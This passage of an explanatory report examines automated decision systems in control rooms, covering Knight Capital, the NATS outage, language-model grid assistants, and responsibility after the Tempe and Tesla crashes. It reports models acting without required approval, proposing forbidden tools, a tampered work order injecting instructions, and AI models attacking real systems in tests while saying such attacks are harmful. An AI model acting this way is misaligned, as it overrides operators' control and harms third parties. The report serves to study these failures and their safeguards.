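The advice in this experiment was never wrong, so accepting more of it could not do harm. In a control room, the same effect could also make experienced operators accept more bad recommendations. The participants weren't operators and weren't handling an emergency. An operator who sees "no advice available" during an overload loses support when they may need it most, so the message should at least specify what the system could not resolve.

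### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a stop

Limits and alarms matter most when the effects of a fault multiply faster than people can diagnose it. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a 45-minute software failure. The US securities regulator, the SEC, described the failure in a 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied. The software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning.

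Knight's order router divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. One of its functions, Power Peg, used a counter to stop sending these smaller orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router without testing whether Power Peg would still stop.

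In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

From about 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to the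 router.

The router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. While the router was still trading, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Power Peg then started on those servers as well.

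| Control | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | None that was adequate |
| Automatic halt when the router behaved abnormally | None |
| Price limit on orders | One that did not cover these 212 orders |
| Firm-wide financial limit that blocks new orders | None |
| Monitoring of positions | A screen that showed no limits, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy |
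| Second person to check new installations | Not required for the router |
| Procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system | None |

The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to the software that sent orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the router almost immediately. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but it held positions from several sources, and the staff could not quickly tell which source the growth came from.

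Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data for live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that system without asking whether other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case.

### Why switching off can be dangerous

Disconnecting the router would have stopped Knight's unwanted trades, although the firm would still have had to sell what it had bought. Other processes can't be stopped so simply, because aircraft need guidance until they land and a grid has to match supply to demand continuously. If dispatch software stops, power plants can keep to their last targets for a while. But if demand rises by 20 MW a minute and the plants under automatic control have 300 MW to spare, operators have 15 minutes to begin dispatching by hand.

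The fallback therefore needs enough capacity to handle the work. The UK's air traffic service, NATS, lacked that capacity in August 2023, when a conventional program that translated flight plans for controllers' screens failed. The program made no decisions, but controllers depended on its output. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the UK Civil Aviation Authority appointed, traces the failure to one flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

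The flight's data included two navigation points with the code DVL, one at Devil's Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in France. The program confused them and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. It shut itself down to avoid sending controllers false data. The backup ran the same software, received the same flight plan and also shut down, so both had stopped within 20 seconds. Each time engineers reconnected the program, a message queue sent the same plan again and caused another shutdown.

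In a busy hour, the program typically handled about 800 flight plans. Staff could enter about 60 by hand, using seven terminals. Controllers had four hours of stored flight data, but it became less accurate as flights changed their routes and times. NATS therefore had to limit traffic long before the stored data ran out. NATS gives the limits in its own investigation:

| Time on 28 August 2023 | Flights allowed per hour |
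|---|---|
| 08:32 | No limit yet; automatic processing stops |
| 11:00 | 360 |
| 12:30 | 60 |
| 13:00 | 30 |
| 15:24 | Limits begin to ease |
| 18:03 | No limit |

The limits did not apply to aircraft already in the air or arriving from outside the European region, and staff exempted another 365 flights. The fallback kept air traffic safe, and NATS found no safety incidents caused by the failure. But airlines cancelled more than 1,600 flights, according to the CAA, and the disruption affected over 700,000 passengers.

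It also took hours to reach the people who could solve the problem. The engineer qualified to restart the whole system was on call at home because of a public holiday, and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS contacted the manufacturer after more than four hours, and the manufacturer estimates it found a solution within 30 minutes. Staff also disagreed about the fallback. Some expected the four hours of stored data to delay any limits until near the end of that period, while those running air traffic knew they would have to impose them earlier. The panel recommended regular rehearsals involving airlines and airports. A report on a 2014 failure had already found too little planning for major incidents.

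NATS estimated that it would need about 200 extra people, at £10.75 million a year, to match 80% of the program's capacity by hand in the busiest seven months. The panel put the total cost of the failure at £75–100 million. Even if the extra staff could prevent all of that, they would pay for themselves only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also argued that so much typing would introduce dangerous errors. The panel accepted that a full manual replacement was not justified, but it wanted NATS to look for cheaper ways to keep more flights moving. It also thought the software should have set the faulty flight plan aside and continued processing the others.

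The CAA (2026) declared the recommendation on fallback arrangements complete in June 2026. On 8 September, NATS had another software failure, in its flight data system. NATS (2026) reports that it handled 6,094 flights that day, compared with about 8,000 expected, and that the cause was unrelated to that of the 2023 failure. A different fault can still expose the same shortage of fallback capacity. The CAA has six months to review the failure, according to Airways Magazine's *UK Regulator to Review NATS Outage as Minister Says Resilience Falls Short*.

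### Giving a system authority in stages

In a staged release, a system gains more authority only after it has produced evidence at the previous stage. This lets an organisation find faults while they can do little harm.

| Stage | What the system does | Evidence that should permit the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Chooses actions for recorded days | It respects every limit, including on the worst days, and at least matches the current method |
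| Live running without authority | Calculates actions from live data, but nobody follows them | It copes with late or missing data, and reviewers understand its serious disagreements with operators |
| Advice | Recommends actions to operators | Few recommendations are seriously wrong, and operators catch errors that trainers have planted |
| Limited execution | Acts alone on a few tasks within narrow limits | It performs well in difficult conditions, and staff have practised stopping it and using the fallback |

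ERCOT's staged trials of its new dispatch software followed part of this sequence. Operators can see how other participants respond to the system's actions only in the execution stage, so that stage should begin with a short period covering only a small part of the process.

Installing new code gradually does not test it unless the code is also used. Knight installed its code over several days, but the orders that would use it did not arrive until 1 August, so the earlier steps did not show how the servers would handle them. Sending one real order to each server, with a strict limit on the resulting trades, could have revealed the fault at little cost.

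In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that loosens human review in steps. Becker's Hospital Review reported that month that an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions, choosing only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, the physician reviews decisions afterwards. After that, the physician checks a weekly sample.

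The next step should not depend on the number of patients alone. If the physician finds no serious error in 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate still extends to 3.6%, and after 500 such cases it extends to 0.7%. Either rate might be acceptable for prescribing a mild skin cream but not for switching a substation. These figures hold only if the physician notices every serious error and later patients resemble the earlier ones.

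An organisation should also be able to reduce the system's authority. It can decide in advance that a serious error, or an unusual number of rejections by the checker, will return the system to the advice stage. After a major software update, the system should go back to replay and live running without authority, because the earlier evidence comes from the old version.

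## What changes when a language model does the planning?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots and AI agents run on such models. In a control room, a language model could read alarms, logs and written procedures, turn an operator's request into a calculation, run it in a simulator or optimiser, and explain the result. In the decision cycle, it mainly takes over proposing actions, while conventional software still predicts their effects.

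In *GridMind* (2025), for example, one agent optimises dispatch and another simulates the loss of each piece of equipment in turn. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) describes work on such systems as "almost entirely experimental rather than deployed".

### From question to recommendation in eGridGPT

eGridGPT is a design for a control-room assistant from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, or NREL. The laboratory's 2024 report sets out 11 steps, which would work as follows for the invented overloaded line. The operator asks how to relieve the line while live measurements and the latest grid estimate stream in. The language model reads both and drafts suggestions that the operator does not yet see. A digital twin simulates them and passes on the most viable. The operator can then add a complication, such as a communications failure, and the twin runs again. A filter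 removes any option that could cause a major disruption, and the operator chooses from the rest. eGridGPT therefore has a human in the loop and no authority to act.

*Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model handling a request for a stability study, which tests how the grid behaves just after a disturbance. The model writes a short program that fetches the files and runs the stability tool. If the result shows outages spreading, the model writes another program to test changes in plant output or switching. This approach is flexible, but each new program could contain a mistake.

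The only test result in the 2024 report is for a clerical task, matching the different names that a grid's live model and its planning model often use for the same equipment. Staff can need weeks to do this. A language model matched the names within a minute, and a simulation based on its matches closely followed the live model. NREL gives no error rate for the matching or for recommended actions. Choi (2025), in *AVEVA PI System + AI*, calls the link to control-room software a proof of concept. By June 2026 the laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies, had a dashboard that uses a locally run model to help with alarms. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, still lists accuracy, extreme events and a lack of training data among the obstacles.

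### A tested assistant for the Greek grid

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) gives much fuller results for an assistant connected to a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. An operator might ask the assistant what would happen if two particular lines failed.

1. The language model returns a structured request that names one of nine approved tools and the two lines.
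2. A separate program, the governance layer, checks that the tool is on the list and the values are valid.
3. This simulation counts as an action with side effects, so the layer asks the operator to approve that exact request. The approval works once and expires after five minutes.
4. A conventional solver calculates the flows and voltages.
5. The layer turns the results into labelled facts. The language model writes an answer that refers to the labels, and the layer fills in the numbers. If the model types a number itself, the layer withholds the answer and shows a plain summary.

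None of the nine tools can switch a line or change a power plant's output. The approvals cover only simulations and forecasts, so this assistant had no authority over the grid either.

The team ran 118 tasks five times each with a small language model, Mistral-Nemo 12B. The model chose the right tool and settings in 96.5% of the 310 runs that tested this, and completed 93.7% of all 590 runs. In every run, the system used only approved tools, stayed within its step limit, waited for approval where required and took its reported numbers from the calculations. When the team removed the layer and ran the tasks three times, the same model carried out all 45 runs that needed approval without getting it. Removing the layer also removed the approval step, so this result shows that the restraint came from the layer. The layer's checks took about 12 milliseconds of a two-second response.

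In 11 of the 310 runs, the model returned genuine numbers for a slightly different request from the one it was given. For example, it retrieved forecast generation instead of forecast demand, or solar output instead of wind, or simulated the neighbouring hour. At that rate, if the errors were independent, an operator who made 40 requests a shift would get at least one such answer on about three shifts in four. Each answer lists its data source and settings, so an operator could notice the error. In this benchmark, a program played the operator and approved the proposals, but Mylonas and colleagues plan to test whether human operators notice such errors.

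### Four differences from a conventional optimiser

The operator now states part of the goal in words. If the operator types "relieve the line cheaply, but don't take risks", the language model might look for the lowest cost with at most a 1% chance of a power cut, which would mean switching the substation. It could just as reasonably set the limit at 0.5%, which would mean using the gas plant. With a conventional optimiser, somebody chose the limit in advance and can defend it, but here it may depend on one sentence typed in a hurry. Designers can prevent this by keeping approved limits and penalties outside the model's control. They can also show the operator the limit the model inferred, although confirming it takes time.

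A language model's answers can also vary between runs, while a conventional solver with the same inputs and settings normally returns the same result. In the Greek test, the team used the model's least random setting, but in three of 60 runs it proposed simulating one line when the task named two. Each task ran five times, so at least one identical request succeeded on some runs and failed on others. At a more random setting, correct tool selection fell from 96.8% to 91.9%.

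A language model can mistake data for instructions. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) gives the example of a tampered work order that tells an assistant to disconnect a heavily loaded line to clear a fault code. A conventional solver might use a wrong line rating if its data is bad, but it cannot take commands from the text of a work order. Mylonas and colleagues included 70 runs with hostile requests, corrupted data or unreliable tools. In those runs, the language model proposed a forbidden tool 15 times, and the layer blocked every attempt.

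The last difference is in the explanations. Engineers can calculate why an optimiser chose an action, for instance by finding the price at which the choice would change. A language model's explanation is more generated text, and nothing guarantees that it describes what produced the choice. Trashchenkov's benchmark, which covers 41 kinds of power-engineering task, records the explanation but does not use it in scoring. The evaluator recalculates the result instead, because a plan that exceeds a generator's limits can come with a persuasive argument.

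Recalculation shows whether the plan works, but not whether the assistant's stated reason was the real one. Engineers can test the reason by changing the condition it cites. If the assistant recommends switching "because demand will soon fall", they can rerun the request with steady demand, repeating it several times because the answers vary. If the assistant keeps recommending switching, the expected fall in demand was not decisive.

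### What a simulator check repairs

An independent simulator catches some of a language model's mistakes and passes others.

| Mistake | Result of the simulator check |
|---|---|
| The language model invents a line loading | The calculated value replaces it |
| It proposes switching that would overload a second line | The check rejects the action, if its grid model is right |
| It simulates 17:00 when the operator asked about 18:00 | The check passes, since the result is correct for 17:00 |
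| It allows a 1% risk when the operator meant 0.5% | The check passes |
| It never proposes the gas plant | There is nothing to check |

Rafy measured how much the second row depends on the grid model. The experiment used a simulated 14-node grid, with a random proposal generator in place of a language model. In 500 simulated attacks, the generator made 421 unsafe proposals, and the check blocked all of them. This was expected, because the same grid model had determined which proposals counted as unsafe. When the lines' real ratings were 20% lower than the modelled ones, the check accepted 30% of the unsafe actions. For example, if the model rates a line at 100 MW but the line can carry only 80 MW, the check will accept an action that loads it to 90 MW.

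*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) compares research systems and finds that most rely on a solver's results without reporting verification as a separate step.

Omitting an option, as in the last row, can be expensive. Suppose the language model sends the simulator only two options, waiting and switching, and unserved energy is valued at €30,000 per MWh. The simulator correctly ranks switching as the cheaper of the two, at €61,000, but the operator never learns that the gas plant would have cost €40,000. Running a conventional optimiser on the same problem would reveal the omission, provided its formula includes the plant.

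Benchmarks have begun to test for incomplete searches. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) examines whether agents stop checking combinations of equipment failures too early, and whether they can find a corrective action for a problem they detect. In *PowerBench* (2026), leading language models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled with questions about several. Many failures came after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed, so better access to data may not be enough to prevent them.

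### Would a stronger model solve this?

The best models of 2026 are far more capable than Mistral-Nemo and would probably confuse wind with solar less often. But tests on other kinds of work suggest that strong models can also stop searching too soon. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it expects of its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the leading models averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later reported that none of the six models tested, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the staff standard. In the research tasks, models tended to rely on their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

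A grid planner that relied on its first attempt would send the simulator one workable plan and stop. A model's preference for its own output should matter less if the simulator scores its plan and the operator's with the same formula. That preference could still matter where the language model does the ranking, as in *GridMind*, where an agent combines line loadings, voltage problems and power cuts into a list of the most critical failures. Epoch AI's tasks had no physical simulator to supply a score, so they can't show how often either problem would affect a control room.

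### Several agents and several advisers

Some designs divide the planning among several language models. Choi and colleagues describe five agents that negotiate a plan for reducing peak demand. One represents the utility, one the market and one the consumers, while a fourth looks for flaws and a fifth summarises the discussion.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) investigated why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification did. A grid team could copy either measure with little effort, but the study did not involve a physical process that keeps running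 while the agents talk, so the benefit there is unknown.

People who receive advice from several systems may also correct the wrong one. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) describes an experiment in which 26 video-game players each played six games, dividing five aircraft between attack and defence. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend, and another recommended how many to send to attack. Players decided once a minute for up to seven minutes, and the effects of each decision emerged later.

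The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players scored higher when they sent defenders late and gradually, but the defence adviser favoured sending them immediately and together. After a poor game, many players kept the same defence and delayed their attack instead. The experiment had no comparison group with a single adviser or with immediate feedback, so it can't show that having several advisers or delayed feedback caused this mistake.

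The same confusion could arise if one assistant forecasts demand, another schedules batteries, and a battery is empty four hours later. The operator might start overriding the battery assistant even though the forecast caused the problem. With complete logs, engineers can replay those four hours twice, correcting one assistant's output each time. If a correct forecast alone would have kept the battery charged, they should start with the forecast.

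### When the simulation was real

A planner that rehearses actions on a digital twin needs a reliable barrier between the twin and the real grid. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

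Telling a model that its target is real may not stop it from attacking. In a separate incident in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute reports that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was real. The model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so its stated judgement was a poor guide to its actions.

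Both organisations were testing hacking ability, and the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks, so the frequency of these attacks is weak evidence of how a grid assistant would behave. Newer Claude models also attacked less in the replays. But a configuration mistake could connect a grid assistant to live equipment in the same way, and telling the assistant that it is in a simulation would not stop its commands from taking effect. Rafy's design instead gives the language model no credentials for the control equipment, and a command can reach the grid only through the checker.

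## Who is responsible when an automated recommendation causes harm?

Holding someone responsible can mean blaming them, requiring them to explain what happened, or making them pay. These can fall to different people. After an accident, an engineer may deserve the blame, a manager may have to explain what happened, and an insurer may pay. When a decision system was involved, blame is usually the hardest of the three to assign, because the system's designers did not choose the particular action and the person on duty may not have understood it.

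### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. The argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual describes how the machine behaves, so the operator answers for what it does within that description, and the manufacturer answers for any departure from it.
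3. A machine that keeps learning in service changes its own rules. Its manufacturer cannot predict what it will do in a given case or read what its neural network has learned. Some errors are unavoidable, because the machine learns by trial and error.
4. The operator often can't supervise it either, because it has more information, acts too fast or handles too many variables.
5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control, and nobody is responsible.

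In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer built a sound learning method but could not have foreseen this result. Matthias adds that society is unlikely to give up such machines, so the responsibility gap will keep growing.

The claim about learning doesn't apply to most of the systems that carry out decisions on power grids today. ERCOT's dispatch software, for example, solves a fixed formula with penalties that people chose. A learned policy that engineers freeze before use is an intermediate case. Engineers can't read it line by line, but they can test it, and it won't change afterwards. The claim about supervision applies more widely, since conventional software can also act too fast for an operator to follow.

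### Replies to the argument

One reply is that people control whether to use a machine, even if they don't control each thing it does. Suppose a grid company lets software switch a substation 500 times, with a 1% chance of a power cut each time. Nobody can predict which switching operation will cause a cut, but the chance of at least one is over 99%. The managers who approved the software knew enough to be held responsible for that risk.

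Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but treats that as separate from responsibility for the particular error. He also argues that a good statistical record doesn't rule out errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for one. This seems too quick. A haulage company that sends out lorries with worn brakes can't know which one will crash, yet we would blame it for the crash. The reply is weaker when a company has tested its system well, warned people and taken a risk that was worth taking, because its decision to use the system then gives nobody a reason to blame it for the rare failure. Matthias compares such cases to ordinary accidents that are nobody's fault, whose costs society spreads through taxes and insurance.

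Another reply is that control is often divided rather than missing. Engineers chose the simulator, a committee set the penalties, a manager decided how many people would be on shift, and an operator approved the action. Each had some control and can bear some responsibility, but each can also blame the others. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the problem of many hands. Dividing responsibility therefore requires evidence of who did what.

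An organisation can also decide before any accident who will answer for each part of the system. This ensures that somebody has to explain a failure and compensate the victims, but it can't make a person blameworthy for an error that nobody could have foreseen. The law already separates compensation from blame in strict product liability, where a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it was not negligent. Assigning these roles can do harm if the person who must answer for the system has no real power over it.

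### When the nearest person absorbs the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology at the operator's expense.

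One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft's automation was conventional. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, which means its wings no longer produced enough lift. Lowering the nose early enough would have saved the aircraft. But the angle became so steep that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to make things worse.

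According to Elish, American news reports focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the sensors, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the parts. Elish attributes this pattern partly to the rules for certifying autopilots. Under these rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover still goes wrong, the failure counts as the pilot's.

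Elish accepts that the pilots made serious errors. Her evidence comes from a few selected accidents, so it shows that operators can absorb too much blame but not how often they do. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a software error in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and by the time newspapers reported the accidents, months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer.

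### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but does not assign blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from data the car recorded.

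| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Is still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back from braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
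| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions whenever its classification of her changed, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent needless emergency stops, and had designed the software not to brake hard if braking could lessen an impact but not prevent it.

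Uber's engineers had chosen these rules rather than leaving the software to learn them, and the company trained its safety drivers to be prepared for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. People at Uber could foresee the danger and had the power to reduce it, so Matthias's argument doesn't fit this case, even though self-driving software relies partly on machine learning.

Uber had also removed other protections. It switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two employees in each car to one. It had cameras facing its drivers but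 rarely reviewed the footage, and it had no dedicated safety manager.

While the car was moving on public roads, the safety driver spent 34% of the time looking down towards where the NTSB said she had put her phone. Records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on another phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against inattention, and that Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed.

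Prosecutors charged Uber's employee but not the company. Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the evidence, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in a one-page letter that did not explain the reasoning. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* reports that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 and that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that her lawyer asked the court to recognise Uber's share of the blame, while the prosecutor said she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

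Elish's argument explains only part of this outcome. The safety driver had more control than the term "crumple zone" suggests, because she could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. However, the NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber should have expected some drivers to stop watching, and it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in the previous year. Her failure does not excuse the company's failure to guard against it, but only she faced criminal punishment.

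### Benavides v. Tesla: a jury divides the fault

A civil jury can assign shares of fault to several parties. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at more than 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked vehicle and one of the two people.

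In 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The verdict against Tesla came to $243 million, made up of $43 million for its share of the compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish.

The trial judge upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026, and Electrek reports that Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026. The Chamber, a business group, wants the court to throw out the whole verdict. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which also supports Tesla, challenges only the punitive damages. It argues that Autopilot met industry standards, that Tesla repeatedly warned drivers to pay attention, and that the jury put most of the fault on the driver. If the court accepted only that argument, Tesla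 would not have to pay the punitive damages, but the division of fault could stand.

The comparison with Tempe has limits. McGee was a customer using a finished product, while Vasquez was an employee testing an unfinished one. A criminal court decides whether a defendant is guilty, and because Uber settled, no jury had to divide the fault for Herzberg's death. Still, both drivers had looked away from the road, and the Florida jury could take McGee's inattention into account without treating the manufacturer as blameless.

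### Is a brief approval a decision?

An operator who approved a harmful action did not necessarily decide on it. The time an operator takes to press a button is also weak evidence of how much they considered. PJM's dispatchers, for example, press it within seconds, but only after minutes of review.

Reports about the war in Gaza describe approvals with far less review. *'Lavender'* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham in the Israeli–Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, cites six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that software called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target. According to the report, officers often checked only that the target was a man.

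The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. In November 2024, a United Nations special committee criticised Israel for using AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight. Israel does not cooperate with the committee, whose statement did not settle how the software worked.

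If the officers' account is right, the approval could not correct the most important error, because checking that a target is a man does not show whether he is a militant or a civilian. If the military's account is right, the analysts made the real decision during their examination, and the length of the final approval would matter much less.

An approval is a genuine decision only if the person has information that could reveal a likely error, enough time to use it, a workable alternative and real freedom to refuse. Someone who has all of these and approves without looking has still made a choice, and can deserve blame for it. Automation bias makes such mistakes more predictable but does not always excuse them. If the pace of work leaves no time to check, the person who set the pace made the more important decision. For example, a manager who schedules 180 approvals an hour has decided to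 allow only 20 seconds for each, on average.

### What a decision record should contain

Investigators can sort out such claims only if they know what each person saw and did. Detailed records helped investigators after the Tempe crash. The safety driver said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no interaction at that time. The car had also recorded its software's classifications, plans and alarms, and video of the driver showed where she was looking.

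The company's decisions were less well documented. Uber told the NTSB that managers sometimes checked the driver videos, but it could not document how often, because it kept a record only when a check found a violation. When records track the operator second by second but leave out the managers, blame will tend to fall on the operator, as Elish warns. Records therefore also have to cover earlier decisions, including who set the penalties and who decided on staffing.

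For the invented overloaded line, suppose the software detects the problem at 14:01, and the line will overload at 14:15. A useful record might contain:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Data that the software used | Line readings and forecast from 14:00; substation breaker listed as healthy |
| Data that the operator saw | The same readings, but no breaker history |
| Options compared | Switch the substation, €21,000 (recommended); gas plant, €40,000; wait, €100,000 |
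| Options dropped earlier | Smaller change at the gas plant, €35,000 |
| Uncertainty | 1% risk of a power cut from switching, based on 200 simulations |
| Weights and who set them | €10,000 per MWh of unserved energy; planning committee, 3 March |
| Software version | Version 4.2, installed on 10 May |
| Time available | Gas plant possible until 14:07; switching possible until 14:14 |
| Staffing and workload | One operator, two other active alarms; staffing approved by the shift manager |
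| Operator's action and reason | Approved switching at 14:06: "cheapest option, breaker healthy" |

The software can fill in everything except the operator's reason, provided that managers enter their own decisions when they make them. During an emergency, the operator should have to give only a few words or choose from a short list. A fuller explanation can wait until the end of the shift, but the record should mark it as a later addition, because people who know the outcome may remember their reasons differently. The log also needs protection against editing by anyone whose conduct it might reveal. (The next section covers logs that the law requires.)

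### Who answers for the overloaded line?

Suppose the operator's approval leads to a power cut because the breaker jams. Two days earlier, a maintenance crew had reported that the breaker was slow. Investigators can trace that report through the organisation to see where people stopped passing it on.

| Party | Questions to answer | Has the most to answer for if the report... |
|---|---|---|
| Software supplier | Did the simulator handle faulty breakers as promised? Did the screen show how uncertain the 1% was? | reached the software, which ignored it despite the specification |
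| Grid company | Why did it value unserved energy at €10,000 per MWh? Did all relevant data reach the software? | never left the maintenance department's computer |
| Shift manager | Was one operator enough? Had earlier overrides or complaints revealed the problem? | was on the screen, but the operator had too many alarms to read it |
| Operator | What did they check, what else did they know, and why did they approve? | was on the screen, and they had time to read it |

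More than one party can be responsible. The supplier may have hidden the warning in a submenu, and the operator may also have had four spare minutes to open it. The committee's value for unserved energy matters too, because a high enough figure would have made the software recommend the gas plant. But the power cut doesn't prove that the committee's figure was too low. Investigators would have to ask whether it was reasonable when the committee chose it.

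Finally, suppose there had been no maintenance report, the 1% estimate had been sound, and everyone had done their job. About one switching in 100 would still cause a power cut, and this might be one of them. There might be nobody to blame, but the grid company would still have to explain why it accepted the risk, and it might owe its customers compensation.

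## What do laws and regulators require?

Regulation sets duties in advance, while courts usually divide responsibility after someone has suffered harm. As of December 2026, no single law covers automated decision systems as a category. The rules for a system depend on whether it uses personal data, whether it counts as AI, what its failure could damage and which industry uses it.

### When a recommendation is legally a decision

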